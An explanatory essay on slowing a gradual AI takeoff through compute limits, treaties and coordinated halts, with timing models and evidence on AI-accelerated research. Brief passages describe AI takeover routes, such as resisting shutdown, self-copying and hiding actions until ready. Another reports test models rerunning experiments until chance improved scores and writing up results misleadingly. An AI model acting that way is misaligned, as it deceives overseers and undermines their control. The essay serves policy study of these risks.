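# Responses to a slow AI takeoff other than alignment: public alarm, limits on computing power and coordinated slowdowns

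## Slow takeoff and the responses that do not depend on alignment

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI that roughly matches human ability to superintelligence, which greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Much of the research on making a takeoff safe concerns alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its developers and users intend. Current alignment methods are imperfect, and better ones may not arrive in time.

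If the takeoff lasts years, people could see the danger, object to it and restrict the technology before they lose control of it, even if nobody has solved alignment. Governments could ration the chips that AI runs on, companies could agree to go slower, rival states could sign a treaty and, in the extreme case, somebody could shut down data centres by force. All of these measures take time, and the main dispute is whether they could be in place before the takeoff ends.

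### How slow is "slow"?

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Speed determines which responses are feasible, because a parliament cannot respond usefully within a few hours. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, sets out Bostrom's model. Intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort going into it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving the system ("recalcitrance"). Effort rises as AI reaches human level, because success attracts money and people. It rises much faster after "crossover", when the system does most of the work of improving itself. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, without excluding a slow one. Some of the group's readers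 were unconvinced. One objected that the effort behind all sorts of projects increases all the time without those projects ending up rivalling the rest of the world.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defined slow takeoff by economic growth instead of elapsed time. His *Takeoff speeds* (2018) counts a takeoff as slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The argument for expecting this is that engineers usually build a slightly worse version of a thing before the thing itself, so slightly worse AI should come first and would already be good enough to upend the economy.

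A slow takeoff in this sense would still be very fast. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, whereas at 3 percent a year a doubling takes about 23 years. The research group AI Impacts looked for exceptions to Christiano's pattern, meaning doublings with no earlier doubling at even a quarter of the speed. Its *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* lists two, both before 3000 BC, and the records are sparse for the older one, around the start of farming. A slow takeoff would therefore follow the usual pattern of acceleration, but with growth far faster than the world economy has ever had.

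A slow takeoff could also feel sudden. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI substitutes perfectly for human labour and its output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a single year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. AI accounts for about 1 percent of total output four years before that year begins and 75 percent when it ends. With a little ordinary growth added, this takeoff counts as slow by Christiano's test, but a legislator who started paying attention when AI made up a tenth of the economy would have three years until the end of that doubling.

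Tom Davidson, who modelled takeoff from trends in computing power, thinks "slow" is a misnomer. According to Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, AI in the model goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Alexander compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual from one millimetre to the next but still very steep.

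Bostrom's "moderate" takeoff and Christiano's "slow" one are therefore much the same, a rise over years with visible stages. Such a rise leaves time for a political response, but economic output may be a late sign that takeoff has begun. In the discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, one scenario has American output doubling in 15 years and then again in 7. An observer would concede that something new was under way only at the end of the second doubling, when the point of no return might already have passed.

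Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejects the gradual picture. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano over the essay, he expected economic growth to stay at around 5 percent a year until the world ended abruptly. He thought regulation and reluctance would keep weaker systems from transforming the economy, and that some abilities matter only when they are complete. For example, an AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing has reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts. If Yudkowsky is right, the visible middle stages would be much less informative than Christiano supposes.

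### Why restraint usually means restraining compute

BlueDot Impact's *How could governments help positively influence the trajectory of powerful AI?* lists three inputs to frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. They are data, algorithms (the instructions by which a model learns from the data) and compute. Compute is processing power, supplied by specialised chips installed by the thousand in data centres that use enormous amounts of electricity. Engineers measure the size of a computing job in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

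Developers need compute both to train a model and to run it. During training, chips process the data and adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Each answer from the finished model then takes a little more compute, so serving millions of users, or running thousands of copies as autonomous workers, also takes a great many chips. A limit on compute therefore constrains both which models a developer can build and how much it can use them.

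Chips are also easier to control than ideas. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes compute as detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, and nobody can buy or operate that many inconspicuously, according to GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*. Because chips are physical objects, a seller or a government can withhold them or take them back, and inspectors can count them. An algorithm, by contrast, fits on a memory stick, and nobody has a good way to count insights.

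The supply chain makes control even easier because a few firms dominate several of its steps. The Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make most of the leading chips. A government with influence over those firms can affect AI projects in other countries.

Better algorithms weaken limits on computing power because they get more out of the same chips. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, treats this as one of the largest problems for any slowdown. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) starts from a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, if the leading developer stopped and a rogue project carried on with a tenth of the leader's compute,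 the project would catch up after a bit more than three halvings, or a little over two years. With a hundredth of the compute, it would need about four and a half years. A pause might also slow algorithmic research, since researchers use chips for their experiments, but AI systems that do research could speed it up.

### From alarm to restraint

The hope is that a slow takeoff will alarm people while there is still time to act. JP Addison (2021) asked on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?*, what people should do if takeoff is slow. One commenter replied that small and medium-sized accidents would become more likely and would scare people early enough to change regulations and buying habits, and that companies that foresaw this would take more care. *The AGI awakeness valley of doom* describes how a slowdown could happen without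 an accident, as general distrust of AI keeps growing, fear for jobs turns it into a political issue, and politicians pass rules that slow the companies down, whether or not they intend to.

In the same 2021 discussion, the alignment researcher Steve Byrnes questioned whether institutions could respond in time. Standards committees are slow, governments are slower, and global treaties are slower still. They would have enough time if takeoff lasted a century, but might not if it lasted ten years.

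The available responses differ mainly in who has to agree. Public pressure needs no agreement, and it can work through job choices and investment as well as votes. A single company can also decide to slow down, and Carlsmith separates two ways of doing so. In "burning a lead", a company that is ahead uses its advantage to do safety work, which gives it only as much time as the lead provides. In "dropping out of the race", it slows down and accepts falling behind, which leaves the remaining racers as dangerous as before.

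A national government can bind all the companies on its territory, for instance by licensing large training runs or capping the compute they use. Countries can try to restrain one another through treaties, export controls on chips and, in extreme cases, sabotage or military strikes on data centres. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about both approaches, but more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international measures, where no government has authority over the countries involved.

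### The case against dismissing a slowdown

For years the people most worried about AI hardly discussed slowing it down. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, called this a mistake in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She had watched colleagues spend a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, then dismiss as delusional the idea of persuading many people not to build a bad one. She complained of a double standard, in which people worked hard to overcome huge obstacles in alignment research but stopped discussing a slowdown once they saw obstacles to it.

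As evidence, Grace lists valuable technologies that societies have held back over safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. By Grace's account, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with quite different cultures became similarly cautious about cloning and gene editing in humans without any explicit agreement.

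The list refutes the claim that nobody can stop a lucrative technology. It is weaker evidence about the most important case, a technology that rival states expect to decide the balance of power. The weapons on the list are the closest match, but Grace wonders in passing whether they are simply not very useful.

Grace also addressed objections to a slowdown, several of them from a post by Scott Alexander. One is that safety advocates have the most influence over careful American companies, so a slowdown might give the lead to reckless companies or other countries. Another is that global coordination looks hopeless. A third is that campaigning against AI companies would alienate the people whose cooperation safety depends on. Byrnes, whom Grace quotes, expected regulation to fail because everyone likes the jobs and cures that research brings, and expected that trying to regulate would lead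 AI researchers to see safety advocates as enemies.

Grace answers the worry about races with a simple game. Two players each choose whether to build. Building costs 1 unit. If only one player builds, the builder takes 10 units from the other. Now add a chance that any building at all destroys everything, costing both players 10. At a 50 percent chance of disaster, the expected results are:

| | Other builds | Other holds back |
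|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You hold back | −10 | 0 |

Each player does best by copying the other, so mutual restraint is stable in this game, as it never is in an ordinary arms race. With the same payoffs but different odds, building is always the better choice when the chance of disaster is below 45 percent, and holding back is always better above 90 percent. Grace acknowledges making up the payoffs, so the exact thresholds are not meaningful, but they show that whether the players race depends on what they believe about the danger. Carlsmith accepts the general point but adds that a player who thinks the risk is imaginary will build whatever the other does, and will see no reason to sign an agreement.

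### Halt, build the brakes, or press on

MIRI holds the most restrictive of the main positions. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), its Technical Governance Team asks governments to build an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and then to use it for a global halt. The halt would last until the field has justified confidence that work can resume without catastrophe, which could take decades. The team compared the halt with three other courses and rated the danger of each. MIRI has since drafted a treaty to put the halt into effect.

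| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project to win the race | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, as now | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| States deter each other by threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Lock-in" means that harmful values or a harmful regime become permanent. The ratings are the judgements of a team that favours the first row, and the team rated a halt on the assumption that it works. It concedes that a halt would be hard to implement, would delay AI's benefits and is not a complete strategy.

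People oppose slowing AI development for different reasons. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016), the philosopher Nicholas Agar responds to Bostrom's suggestion that the threat might justify delay. He grants that AI poses problems nobody can yet solve, but argues that we can rationally expect some unsolved problems to be solved, and that these are no reason to stop. Others think the race is real and that the right side should win it. Carlsmith cites a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the chip supply, gain a clear lead, and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. This would restrain the coalition's rivals but would not necessarily slow its own AI development.

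Carlsmith's own position lies between a halt and a race. Carlsmith thinks safe development needs progress on safety, the ability to evaluate risk, and "capability restraint", which is the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. The immediate task is "building the brakes", so that restraint is possible if stronger evidence of danger appears. MIRI's Off Switch is similar, but Carlsmith wants alignment research to continue during a slowdown, with AI systems doing much of it, and wants a procedure for approving the next step once it is safe enough. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, would instead use the time to enhance human intelligence, because they think people as clever as today's cannot solve alignment.

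Much of Carlsmith's essay compares ideal restraint with what real institutions would deliver. Ideal restraint binds everybody, starts and stops for good reasons, and has no side effects except delay. Even that delay does harm, since people die whom a safe superintelligence might have saved, and a pandemic or nuclear war could come first. Carlsmith puts the yearly risk at about 0.75 percent for an individual's death and 0.1 percent for a civilisation-ending catastrophe unrelated to AI. Another year of waiting is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by more than some amount between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith expects the first few years to achieve this easily and is less sure about decades. In a 2026 analysis that counts only people now alive and assumes a 2.5 percent yearly risk of death, Bostrom finds a slowdown worthwhile for a few years at most.

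Real restraint creates other problems. A national regulator can inspect a company's secrets and keep them confidential, just as aviation authorities certify aircraft without building any. No neutral body could do this between the United States and China, because each would expect inspectors to leak its methods to the other. Merging all AI development into one international project would remove that obstacle but concentrate an alarming amount of power. Democracies that slow down might lose their lead to authoritarian states. A pause can also build up unused capacity (an "overhang"), such as stockpiled chips, that allows a sudden jump when development resumes.

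Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition controlling compute could still be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years, and perhaps much longer. A halt of several decades, which MIRI thinks may be necessary, would be harder to enforce because hidden work on algorithms would need fewer chips each year.

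## How much time a gradual takeoff leaves

Restraint works only if it arrives while somebody can still impose it. That gives a simple condition:

W > R + D + I

W is the time between the first recognisable warning and the point when people can no longer intervene. R is the time people take to recognise the warning, D is the time they take to decide on a response, and I is the time they take to carry it out.

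W starts when the evidence exists, even if nobody has understood it yet, so every month spent arguing about what the evidence means uses up a month of W. The end of W is much harder to date. Intervention might become impossible when AI systems can resist shutdown or copy themselves to computers that nobody controls. It might also become impossible earlier and less dramatically, once an army or an economy depends on the systems so heavily that no government would dare switch them off.

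A government can reduce D and I by drafting the law and counting the chips in advance, which is the practical case for Carlsmith's "building the brakes". A partial restriction that slows development lengthens W, which leaves more time to introduce a stronger one.

A takeoff that lasts years may leave much less time than that to respond. If progress speeds up along the way, most of the change comes near the end, so an alarm that sounds halfway through the change may leave very little time.

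### Why the second half is so short

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts numbers on this. The takeoff in the model begins with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. An index F measures capability and rises from 0 to 1 between those two milestones. Its speed at any moment is

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

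K is the compute a developer has installed and x is the share used to make models more capable, so xK is research compute. The exponent ε is one half, so research compute has diminishing returns, and quadrupling it only doubles the pace. φ(F) is the help that AI gives to AI research, and it grows tenfold over the takeoff. Compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year, which doubles the pace even if the models give no extra help.

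These two sources of acceleration multiply each other. If half of all compute goes into capability research, the takeoff lasts 18 months. F reaches one half at about month 15, so the second half takes about three months.

Gan says these numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumes the tenfold rise and the square root. The group's published forecasts for this stretch have medians between 9 and 18 months, but they also give it a one-in-ten chance of taking at least 3.6 to 15.5 years, depending on the forecast.

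If the alarm comes at the halfway point, R, D and I must fit into three months. If a legislature took one month to accept the warning and another to pass a law, regulators would have one month to find the data centres, issue orders and make sure the owners obeyed.

One might expect a takeoff of twice the length to leave twice the time. Gan also runs the model with a 36-month takeoff, keeping the growth of compute as before, and the equation for the date at which AI reaches each level of capability is

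t(F) = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γT) − 1) × (1 − 10^(−F)) / 0.9]

where T is the length of the whole takeoff in months and γ is ln 2 / 12, the yearly doubling. Setting F to one half gives month 15.1 for the 18-month takeoff and month 31.9 for the 36-month one. The slower takeoff therefore leaves 4.1 months after the alarm instead of 2.9. Eighteen extra months of takeoff have added about five weeks where they were most needed.

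The same equation gives the time left after earlier and later alarms:

| Share of the distance covered at the alarm | Months left, 18-month takeoff | Months left, 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| 25% | 7.0 | 10.3 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| 75% | 1.0 | 1.4 |

However large T becomes, the time left after the halfway point never exceeds 4.8 months. In this model, a longer takeoff starts more slowly, which gives the developer more years to accumulate chips before the halfway point, so the second half goes by nearly as fast as in a shorter takeoff. A slower takeoff therefore hardly helps people unless they become alarmed early.

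Weak measures also do little once half the distance has been covered. If nobody installed another chip after month 15 of the 18-month takeoff, the second half of the distance would take 3.2 months instead of 2.9. Taking three quarters of the compute away from capability research, while the total stock kept growing, would stretch it to 5.4 months. Because of the square root, a response that late has to cut research compute almost to nothing to gain much time. Gan also assumes that three quarters of the risk of catastrophe lies in this second half, so most of the danger would come after a late alarm.

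All of this depends on progress accelerating. If compute stopped growing and better models gave no extra help with research, progress would be steady, and an alarm at the halfway point would leave half the takeoff, 9 or 18 months. F is also an abstract index that nobody can measure directly, and people may lose the ability to intervene before or after F reaches 1. Warnings could also come before the takeoff starts, which would add months or years to W that the model leaves out.

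### How long past alarms took

Societies have usually needed years to get from an alarm to a binding rule.

| Alarm or proposal | Restriction | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists report the Antarctic ozone hole, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol in force, January 1989 | 3 years 7 months |
| Castle Bravo nuclear test, March 1954 | Partial Test Ban Treaty in force, October 1963 | 9 years 7 months |
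| European Commission proposes the AI Act, April 2021 | Act in force, August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| Wuhan reports a cluster of pneumonia cases, 31 December 2019 | Wuhan goes into lockdown, 23 January 2020 | 23 days |

The rules prompted by the ozone hole and the nuclear test, and the AI Act, each took longer to come into force than Gan's entire 36-month takeoff. Even if the alarm had come on the first day, the takeoff would have finished before the rule was in force.

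Both counts start late, so they understate how long the responses took. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone. The protocol came into force more than 14 years after their paper. The count for the AI Act starts from the Commission's finished proposal, by which time the Commission had already done much of the work of recognising the problem and had partly decided what to do. That proposal had no rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released 19 months later. Legislators added such rules during the negotiations, and the rules began to apply in August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release.

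Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test, exploded with about two and a half times the expected force. Its fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and India's prime minister called for a halt to testing within weeks. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union voluntarily stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. The test ban treaty came only after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The three governments then signed it within ten months, after final talks in Moscow that took under two weeks. They reached agreement partly by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

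So a good part of those nine years was due to a lack of urgency, and frightened governments can move faster. Their speed depends on what they have already prepared. In 1963 the negotiators had years of technical talks behind them, and the Montreal negotiators could build on a framework convention that governments had signed two months before the ozone hole paper appeared.

Covid-19 showed that governments can act within weeks. Italy confined its whole population on 9 March 2020, about two and a half weeks after doctors found the first locally acquired case. Governments responding to the pandemic already had legal powers to impose quarantine, they needed no other country's consent, and their hospitals were filling up. Even so, Britain did not order people to stay at home until 23 March, 12 weeks after Wuhan reported its outbreak and two weeks after Italy's lockdown.

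If the harm were visible and the legal powers existed, an AI emergency could resemble the pandemic, and a domestic order to stop large training runs might take weeks. An agreement among rival states would probably take much longer, as the test ban did. The table makes the historical record look better than it is, because it includes only alarms that led to binding rules.

### Is AI research already speeding up?

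Gan's short second half depends on AI accelerating AI research, and by late 2026 there was some direct evidence on whether this happens. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

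Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that it drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. An earlier report, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), also found a speed-up on three of four measures. It traced the speed-up to reasoning models, which are a new type of product and not an example of AI doing the research.

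Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore cannot check the strongest part of the case.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimates how much research labour must grow to produce a doubling. (Cotra is on METR's staff but did not work on the report.) Capability depends on both training compute and methods, so if only the methods are improving faster, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the estimate to roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Cotra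 adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

The time left depends largely on whether the speed-up compounds. In *Updates from METR report*, the takeoff modeller Davidson (2026) takes the findings as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips. A twofold speed-up without running short of compute rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks, but a shortage of chips for experiments could still slow progress a little later. In the terms of Gan's equation, the measured speed-up shows that φ is rising, but not that it will go on to rise tenfold.

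Anthropic has an official threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra, the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation plausibly explains the increase. In early November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it might imminently meet the threshold, and on 10 November it said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

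Even the company that had the data took a while to recognize the acceleration. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document expressed less certainty, and that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The filing came almost four months after 15 July, which is about as much time as the 36-month takeoff leaves after the halfway point.

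The speed of progress is at least a better warning sign than a capability milestone. In Gan's scenario, progress reaches double its starting pace at about month 7 of the 18-month takeoff, leaving 11 months, and at about month 10 of the 36-month takeoff, leaving 26. These timings do not apply to Anthropic, because Gan starts counting only once AI has automated machine learning engineering, the doubling in the model includes growth in compute, and METR compared the present with 2024 and 2025.

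In November 2026, OpenAI published another kind of measurement, the pretraining loss of 13 models, all tested on the same sample of its own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first and largest stage of training, so lower is better. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) in the hope that companies could use them for shared safety standards. METR then fitted a trend to the data, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss (on a logarithmic scale) had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, about seven times faster.

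Another possible explanation is that the jump came from a backlog of ordinary human research, in which case the curve should flatten again. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. The company's president described the model that appeared around the bend in the curve as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

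Loss is also an incomplete guide to what a model can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, with roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. A sevenfold change in the slope of the loss is therefore not a sevenfold change in the pace of AI. Despite its redactions, the METR study of Anthropic is better evidence for acceleration because it covers both what the models could do and how the company produced them.

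The best evidence on the other side comes from *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether AI could make a discovery by itself. Epoch chose a training method that human researchers had recently published and two models that had never seen the paper, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model got 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access, and had to invent a method that improved on a strong baseline by as much as the published one did.

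Neither model came close to matching the human method. Sol achieved 35 percent of its gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after correcting for how much Sol's approach slowed training. Sol seems to have done this by copying methods it already knew. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and wrote up the results misleadingly. Newer models that had probably memorised the paper still failed to match its result, which suggests that carrying out ideas was a bottleneck as well as coming up with them.

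Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but they call recent progress exceptionally fast. The next month, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported a similar result for ordinary office work. On every task, all six models fell short of the standard that Epoch expects of its own employees.

These failures are compatible with METR's finding. Anthropic's researchers choose the problems, discard the bad results and give the well-specified parts to machines, which can make the researchers much faster even if the machines would do poorly alone. Epoch's test also covers only one discovery and used models that have since been overtaken. Overall, the evidence favours an accelerating curve like Gan's over steady progress, because a measurable speed-up arrived well before full automation, but it doesn't support any particular number of months.

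### Does slow adoption give policy time?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think estimates of the time available should be based on how quickly AI is adopted, rather than how quickly its methods advance. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates the invention of AI methods from the building of useful products, and both from adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. They argue that society feels the effects only through adoption, which is slow.

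Electricity is the essay's main precedent. Factories saw little benefit for nearly 40 years after the first power stations, because the large gains came only after owners had redesigned buildings and production lines around electric motors and retrained workers. Generative AI seems to have spread faster, but many people use it only lightly. The essay cites an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults used it, but that use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. In medicine and other fields where mistakes can kill people, caution and regulation slow adoption further. Many products can also improve only through real-world use, as self-driving cars did over years on the road.

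If the important effects take decades, W is also decades long, and even a response as slow as the nuclear test ban would be fast enough. Courts, regulators and insurers could deal with AI's harms as they appear, as they did with earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer policies that make society resilient to mistakes. They oppose drastic restrictions on development because they expect these to concentrate power in a few hands.

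The obvious reply is that development inside a laboratory need not wait for anyone else to adopt AI. A company that builds a better research assistant can use it the same day, without having to persuade a hospital board or rebuild a production line, and its staff are as well placed as anyone to work around the tool's defects. Most of Gan's takeoff could happen inside a few laboratories while the rest of the economy was still running pilot projects.

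The two sides disagree most about whether that would be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a capable AI system gains power only when people deploy it and give it authority, which they can decline to do. Those who fear a takeoff answer that some routes to power need very little adoption. A system could break into other computers, somebody could steal it, or its developer could use it to gain a decisive lead over everyone else. *AI as Normal Technology* is persuasive about the time available to deal with harms that spread through ordinary commercial use, but it is much less reassuring about a system that becomes dangerous before it has any customers.

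Slow adoption also reduces the time available to respond, because it makes the acceleration harder to notice. People who know AI mainly as a mediocre office assistant have little reason to suspect that research at the leading companies has doubled its pace. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that until recently, anyone looking only at publicly released models could have argued that the rate of progress had not changed apart from a single jump. The acceleration became hard to deny only once the data included unreleased Anthropic models.

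## Whether warnings are recognised and acted on

Few people will notice that research inside a laboratory has sped up. A disaster or a near miss is harder to overlook, so people who hope for a political response often count on a warning shot. This is a harmful or alarming AI event that reveals a larger danger while there is still time to act. A good warning shot shortens both R and D, because it shows people the danger and makes them impatient for a decision.

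An event can be terrible without doing either. To lead to restraint on AI, it has to meet most of these conditions:

| Condition | How an event can fail to meet it |
|---|---|
| It comes early enough | A pandemic made with AI's help could overwhelm governments while AI development carries on |
| People feel it | Hackers cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015, but only for a few hours, and it made little impression abroad |
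| It is sudden | Armed drones and robots have entered warfare step by step, with no single moment of shock |
| It is unexpected | Experts have predicted AI-assisted cyberattacks for years, so another one changes few minds |
| People blame AI | Scientists still argue about where Covid-19 came from, and a virus need not show that AI helped design it |
| It turns people against further development | Commanders who see AI find targets faster want more of it |
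| A workable response is ready | Politicians in a hurry adopt whatever proposal is already drafted, which may be a weak one |

The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the south-eastern United States, did not reach the pipeline's controls. The company shut the pipeline down anyway, drivers began panic buying, and the White House got involved. The attack on Ukraine's power grid was more sophisticated, but Americans barely noticed it. Public alarm seems to depend more on disruption to daily life than on technical seriousness. The most informative signs of an AI system escaping control may not cause such disruption, so they may raise little alarm.

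A slow takeoff gives people time to respond, but it can also make them less likely to do so. If each step is only a little worse than the one they have already accepted, they get used to it.

Alarm can also make countries speed up. Most Americans were vaguely aware of Soviet progress on bombs and missiles but didn't worry much about it until the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957. Within a year, Congress had responded to this warning by passing the National Defense Education Act, which put large sums into education, and the space race was under way.

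### How disasters change policy

Political scientists call such shocks focusing events. John Kingdon coined the term in 1984, and Thomas Birkland later defined it more strictly. Birkland's "potential focusing event" is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or is a sign of harm to come, affects a definable place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. He says "potential" because nobody can tell in advance which events will change anything. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) applies his definition to Covid-19.

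Some disasters lead to changes in law or policy. The Exxon Valdez oil spill off Alaska in March 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later. The attacks of 11 September 2001 changed airport security worldwide. School shootings get a lot of attention but seldom change American law, because the issue is so contested that rival groups fill the debate with their own accounts of the problem. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that groups often try to expand or contain an issue after a focusing event. After an AI incident, the company responsible for the system would be well placed to contain the issue, since it holds the records of what the system did.

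Public attention also fades. In 1972 Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first only specialists care about the problem. Then the public discovers it with alarm and is enthusiastic about solving it, until people realise what a solution would cost. Interest declines, and afterwards the issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, a 1985 test of the idea, found that organisational activity peaked while public concern was highest or just afterwards, so a proposal that takes years to draft will arrive too late. For AI, the cost could be especially discouraging. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), roughly 40 percent of the stock market is now tied to expectations about AI.

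Birkland is more hopeful than Downs, because a law passed during the alarm can stay in force after people lose interest. But his theory fits sudden events best. DeLeo and colleagues found that Covid-19 dominated the agendas of Congress and the press without meeting the definition of a focusing event. It was neither sudden nor a surprise to experts, and when DeLeo and colleagues wrote, it had led to little learning that would help with the next outbreak. Slow problems usually reach politicians through indicators, such as case counts, which have the effect of a sudden event only when they accumulate very quickly.

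Most evidence about a slow takeoff also comes as indicators, such as benchmark scores and estimates of research speed. DeLeo and colleagues add that a single event rarely creates an opportunity for new policy, and that such opportunities tend to arise as experience accumulates. This is encouraging if takeoff produces a long series of minor incidents, but much less so if there is time for only one or two.

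### Why a clear warning may never come

Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that no event would settle whether artificial general intelligence is near. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* draws on a 1968 experiment in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Students responded 75 percent of the time when alone, but only 10 percent of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody responded, even when the smoke made them cough. Yudkowsky attributes this to each student wanting to look calm and taking everyone else's calm as a sign that all was well. A fire alarm lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so leaving is no longer embarrassing.

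Yudkowsky expected no equivalent of a fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the breadth of human ability), because people could dispute every sign of it. When a computer does something that seemed to require real intelligence, people learn partly that AI has improved and partly that the task was easier than they thought. Yudkowsky thinks people mostly learned the second from Deep Blue's victory over the world chess champion in 1997. Experts are little help in predicting timing, even for their own inventions. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later.

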